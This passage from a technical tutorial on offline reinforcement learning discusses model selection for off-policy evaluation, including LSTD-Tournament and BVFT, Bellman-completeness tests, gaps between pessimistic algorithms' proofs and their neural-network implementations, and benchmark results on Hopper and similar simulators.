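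In the clinic example where only 0.1% of the records were at (High, full), the true ratios for the full-dose policy give 9.2%, the reciprocal of the average ratio of 10.9. If the High patients who received full doses had received half doses instead, the ratios on the recorded pairs would give 90%. The worse dataset gets the higher score because the formula leaves out the tenth of the policy's occupancy that has no records.

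Realizability is partly testable. If $f$ is $Q^\pi$, then for every function $g$ of the state and action,

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[g(s,a)\,\big(f(s,a) - r - \gamma f(s',\pi)\big)\big] = 0.$$

The error isn't squared, so the double-sampling problem doesn't arise. The function $g$ is called a critic. If every $f$ in $F$ has a critic that makes the average clearly nonzero, $F$ doesn't contain $Q^\pi$. But an $f$ whose average is near zero for every critic may still be wrong wherever there are no records.

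### Choosing between candidate functions

A practitioner usually trains several networks with different settings and has to choose one. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, point out that practitioners can tune a training algorithm by estimating the return of each policy it produces, but the estimation methods that avoid exponential variance have settings that also need tuning.

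Held-out records aren't enough to choose between two functions, even when one of them is exactly $Q^\pi$. In the Well and Ill example, the naive squared loss was lower for the wrong function $g$ than for the true $q$, and the corrected loss couldn't distinguish them without a helper class. The practitioner would have to know which functions to put in that class.

BVFT, introduced earlier as a learning algorithm, builds the helper class from the candidates themselves:

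1. Take two candidates and group the state-action pairs that have roughly equal values under both.
2. Within each group, average the first candidate's regression targets.
3. Measure how far the first candidate is from these averages.
4. Repeat against every other candidate, and score the first one by its largest distance.
5. Choose the candidate with the lowest score.

Start, Well and Ill have different values under $q$ and $g$, so each forms its own group. With unlimited data, the averages for $g$ are 0.9, 1 and 0, which reveals its error at Ill, while $q$ has a distance of zero. With little data, nearly every record can end up in its own group, in which case averaging does nothing and the score becomes the naive loss again.

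Liu and colleagues replace the groups with a linear class whose two features are the candidates. If one of them is $Q^\pi$, then $Q^\pi$ is linear in these features, and LSTDQ needs no completeness. Their method, LSTD-Tournament, gives candidate $Q_i$ the loss

$$\max_k \Big|\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[Q_k(s,a)\,\big(Q_i(s,a) - r - \gamma Q_i(s',\pi)\big)\big]\Big|,$$

so the candidates also serve as the critics. In the example, the loss is 0 for $q$ and 0.1 for $g$.

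When $Q^\pi$ is one of $m$ candidates, the error in the estimated return is at most

$$\frac{24\,V_{\max}^3}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(8m/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of the LSTDQ matrices for pairs that include $Q^\pi$. Halving the error takes four times as much data, compared with sixteen times for BVFT. The constants are very loose. In the Well and Ill example $\sigma$ is 0.038, so for $\delta = 0.05$ and an error of 0.1 the formula asks for about 230 million records. With 500 records, the noise in $q$'s loss is only about 0.016, so the method would already choose correctly almost every time.

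A small $\sigma$ may or may not be a problem. In the Tsitsiklis and Van Roy example at $\gamma = 5/6$, if the candidates are the true zero function and the function with values 1 and 2, the LSTDQ matrix is singular and both losses are zero, so the candidates tie even with unlimited data. But $\sigma$ is also tiny when two candidates are nearly identical, and then either choice is fine.

van der Laan and colleagues avoid the false alarm by using the differences $h = Q_i - Q_j$ as critics. If $Q_j$ is the true function, $h$ is exactly the error of $Q_i$. They also subtract a quarter of $|\mathbb{E}_\mu[h(s,a)(h(s,a)-\gamma h(s',\pi))]|$ from each score. The subtraction matters when no candidate is exactly right, because a very bad opponent could otherwise give even the best candidate a high score.

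Their guarantee then allows for misspecification. It requires that, whenever $Q_j$ is the best candidate, the magnitude of the quantity inside the absolute value is at least $\kappa$ times the mean square of $h$. If the data come from the evaluated policy's steady state, $\kappa$ is $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the chosen function's error is then at most 39 times that of the best candidate, plus a statistical term. A user can check the $\kappa$ condition by estimating the ratio of that magnitude to the mean square of $h$ for every pair of candidates.

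It fails for the tie at $\gamma = 5/6$. A second version weights each record by an estimated density ratio, which removes the need for $\kappa$. With the true ratios for a policy that starts in $x_1$, the wrong function in that example gets a score of 0.33 and the true one gets 0. However, the user now has to estimate the density ratio well.

### Testing the selectors

Testing selection methods requires candidates of known quality, which Liu and colleagues obtained from simulators of Hopper, a one-legged robot. They built one set of 15 simulators with different gravity and another of 15 with different amounts of random force, and treated one simulator in each set as the real environment. Each candidate is the target policy's Q-function in one of the simulators, so the candidates include the true Q-function and realizability holds by construction.

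Each dataset had 3,200 transitions. A selector needs a candidate's values only at the recorded state-action pairs and next states, so there are 6,400 values per candidate. Liu and colleagues estimated each value by averaging 128 simulated episodes of up to 1,024 steps, which avoided any distortion from training a network.

LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable method in Liu and colleagues' main comparison. BVFT mostly matched the naive squared loss, as expected when its groups are too small. When the candidates are whole simulators, they can supply the missing helper class, because each simulator's Bellman operator can be applied to each candidate's value function. LSTD-Tournament generally beat selectors that use this extra information too, although the researchers had expected those selectors to do better.

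When the data came from a very different policy, no method did well in every environment, and LSTD-Tournament did worse than random choice in one. All methods also had larger errors when the set of candidates was further from the true simulator.

van der Laan and colleagues reran the comparison on the same released data. The table gives the mean absolute error of the estimated return, in units of return.

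| Selection method | Main settings | Poor coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Differences as critics, unweighted | 1.78 | 5.26 |
| LSTD-Tournament, as in the formula | 2.46 | 6.50 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised | 3.09 | 8.04 |
| Naive squared loss | 6.75 | 12.02 |

Poor coverage roughly tripled the best method's error, a larger effect than the difference between that method and either version of LSTD-Tournament.

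### Residual tests for linear classes

For linear functions and a fixed policy, the records permit a direct test of completeness. The backup of $f = \phi^\top\theta$ is

$$(T^\pi f)(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{j=1}^d \theta_j\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi_j(s',\pi)\mid s,a\big].$$

This is linear in $\phi$ for every $\theta$ exactly when the reward and each expected next feature are linear in $\phi$. Checking these conditions takes $d+1$ ordinary regressions, one for the reward and one for each next feature, with labels taken from the records. If a more flexible regression predicts any of these labels clearly better on held-out data, the class isn't complete.

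In the Tsitsiklis and Van Roy example, the next feature is always 2, so a constant predicts it perfectly. The best linear prediction is 1.2 in one state and 2.4 in the other, with a mean squared error of 0.4. The test therefore shows that the linear class is incomplete before anyone runs fitted-Q evaluation. The labels depend on $\pi$, so a user has to repeat the test for each policy. There is no such finite list of regressions for a neural network.

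*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* proposes the simpler diagnostic of fitting linear value functions and checking whether held-out Bellman residuals grow with the horizon. Growth would indicate that the features are inadequate. But squared residuals include the variance of the next state's value, which also tends to grow with the horizon because the value sums more rewards. Multiplying the residual by a critic instead of squaring it avoids this problem, because the noise then averages to zero.

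The choice of critic affects which errors a check detects. In the example with states U and V, where PEVI's penalised function fell outside the linear class, the mean squared residual is only about $0.0001\beta^2$, but the average residual over trajectories from V is about $0.1\beta$, ten times the penalty there. Someone who looked only at the mean squared residual could easily miss the error at V.

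Small residuals don't guarantee accurate values either. A value function that is 10 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of only 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.99$. A value function whose error alternates between +1 and −1 along a path has Bellman errors of nearly 2, yet its estimate of the return is off by only 1. Fujimoto and colleagues argued in 2022 that Bellman error is a poor substitute for value error. Liu and colleagues accept the criticism but reply that there is no clear alternative, and that the poor results often come from a lack of coverage, which would cause any method to fail.

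### Where neural-network implementations leave the proofs

PSPI, the tractable version of Bellman-consistent pessimism, finds the lowest plausible value function for the current policy by solving a minimax problem. Minimax training is hard to tune with neural networks, so implementations use temporal-difference updates, which fit values to targets built from later values. Jiang and Xie explain that this breaks the guarantee. In a finite-horizon problem, the updates fix the later values first, so pessimism about the starting state can no longer lower them. The proof that each policy's score is a valid lower bound then fails.

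In the example with medicines A and B, the policy that gives B and then the rare treatment had a version-space bound of 0. If the algorithm first fixes the rare treatment's value at its observed average of 0.9 and is pessimistic only about the first step, the bound rises to about 0.85, which is higher than A's 0.53. ATAC's objective avoids this mistake by lowering the value of the policy's actions at all recorded states, but a tuning constant, rather than a confidence bound, determines how much it lowers them.

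PSPI's policy update is also burdensome, because computing the current policy requires storing every earlier value function, which can mean dozens of networks. So practitioners usually train a single policy network instead. The proof bounds the optimisation error in each state separately, but Li, Zhang and Jiang showed that one network with shared parameters can't guarantee such a bound.

PEVI is easier to adapt because its regressions can use networks directly, but the penalty is difficult to adapt. A common heuristic applies the linear formula to the features in the network's last layer. This treats learned features as known and correct, so the quantifier's inequality may fail, in which case the induction no longer shows that the estimates are lower bounds. If the last layer gives two states the same features, they get the same penalty, even if their records are very different.

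Ensemble penalties use disagreement between networks instead of the formula, and they may not satisfy the same inequality. Ni and colleagues found that disagreement varies widely even within a dataset, with low values at frequently visited state-action pairs and a long tail of high values at rare ones. A penalty should follow this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that the penalty is large enough.

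Other algorithms keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy by penalising the KL divergence between their action probabilities. This penalty is meant to replace the coverage assumption, but it limits the probability ratio only weakly because it depends on the ratio's logarithm. If the behaviour policy takes an action once in a million decisions and the learned policy takes it 1% of the time, the KL divergence is only 0.08. In a one-state problem, however, $C_\pi$ is 10,000, and even the average ratio under the learned policy is about 101. Converting errors on the data into errors under $d^\pi$ then multiplies the mean squared error by up to 10,000.

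The penalty can also be too strict because, like importance sampling, it depends on the product of action ratios over a trajectory, which can be exponentially large in $H$ even when $C_\pi$ is only 2.

### Experiments on trained networks

In *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (2021), Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues tested whether good learned features are enough. On six standard control tasks, they trained an agent online, took its final policy as the target and used the last layer of its value network as features. They estimated the target policy's value with linear methods, using a million transitions from that policy plus varying amounts of other data. They chose the regularisation that gave the smallest true error, which an offline user couldn't do in practice.

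The table shows the root-mean-square error of LSTD on two of the tasks. The true values averaged about 321 for Hopper and 337 for Walker2d.

| Data | Hopper | Walker2d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target policy only | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| Plus 0.5 million random transitions | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| Plus 1 million | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| Plus 2 million | 16.9 | 67.8 |

If the function class is complete, extra data should do little harm. The error bound depends on $C_\pi/n$, and adding other records to a fixed number from the target policy raises $C_\pi$ by at most the same proportion as $n$. The bound applies because, for linear functions, minimising the corrected loss gives the same solution as LSTDQ. Yet the errors grew five- to eightfold, which suggests that the features weren't complete. However, the actual error can grow while staying below an upper bound, and Wang and colleagues say they couldn't verify the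 theoretical assumptions.

Fitted-Q evaluation often did much worse. With a million transitions added from a weaker policy, its error exceeded the gap in value between the two policies in 19 of 24 cases and was above 1,000 in nine of them.

Wang and colleagues trace such growth to a matrix $L$, which can be computed from the recorded features and the features at the next state. Each round multiplies the existing error by $\gamma L$. In the two-state example of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, $\gamma L$ is 1.08 at $\gamma = 0.9$, which is the 8% growth per round found earlier. A user can therefore check for this instability in advance. They also prove that realizability is enough if the feature covariance at the next step is less than $1/\gamma^2$ times the covariance in the data, in every direction. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the next-step covariance can exceed the data covariance by only 2%.

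Errors were also large in later experiments with neural networks. van der Laan and colleagues trained 60 networks by fitted-Q evaluation in each of 220 settings, covering four simulated robots, five levels of data quality and eleven target policies. After selection with 3,200 held-out transitions, the average error was about 0.6 of the range of policy values in each environment, which makes it hard to rank policies. The naive squared loss gave 0.73, and the better selectors barely differed from one another. These errors depend on the quality of both the candidates and the selection, so we can't tell from them which assumption failed.

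Standard versions of these robot simulators have deterministic transitions, so Liu and colleagues had to add random forces to Hopper. The double-sampling problem arises only when transitions are random, so a good score on a deterministic benchmark is not evidence that a network class is complete.

Good benchmark results also don't show that an algorithm's lower bounds are valid. Ni and colleagues removed explicit pessimism, and their algorithm was still competitive with leading conservative algorithms across 33 datasets, with the best published results on seven. Versions that simulated only a few steps ahead overestimated values and failed. Simulating 64 to 512 steps controlled the overestimation, because the learned value at the end of a longer simulation has less weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$, its weight is 0.53 after 64 steps and 0.006 after 512. The algorithm instead relies on its simulated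 rewards being accurate for that many steps.

### What approximation theory requires of the data

Large networks can approximate any sufficiently smooth function, which may make realizability more plausible. Wu, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Network Approximation for Pessimistic Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use this fact to analyse a pessimistic algorithm whose value function and policy are both networks. One part of their error bound shrinks as the dataset grows, and the other becomes negligible when the limit on the Bellman error is tight. The data need to cover only certain policies, and records may depend on one another if that dependence fades over time.

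The main assumption is that the target functions are smooth. If the Bellman backups are also smooth, a large enough network class is nearly Bellman-complete. But smoothness depends on the environment. For example, in a walking task where an episode ends when the robot falls, two almost identical states can have very different values.

Smoothness also becomes less useful as the number of dimensions grows. In ordinary regression, if all we know is that a function's slope is bounded, the best possible error shrinks like $n^{-1/(2+k)}$ in $k$ dimensions. Hopper has 11 state variables and 3 action variables, so $k = 14$ and halving the error would take about 65,000 times as much data. Wu and colleagues obtain better rates when the data lie near a low-dimensional set or the target functions have a simple structure. With three effective dimensions, halving the error in the regression example would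 take 32 times as much data.

Low-dimensional data make the regression easier but can make coverage worse. If the behaviour policy always takes the same action in a given state, the data lie on a thin surface in the space of states and actions. A policy whose continuous actions differ even slightly leaves that surface, so its $C_\pi$ is infinite. Any guarantee for such a policy must come from the smoothness of the function class, not from the density ratio.
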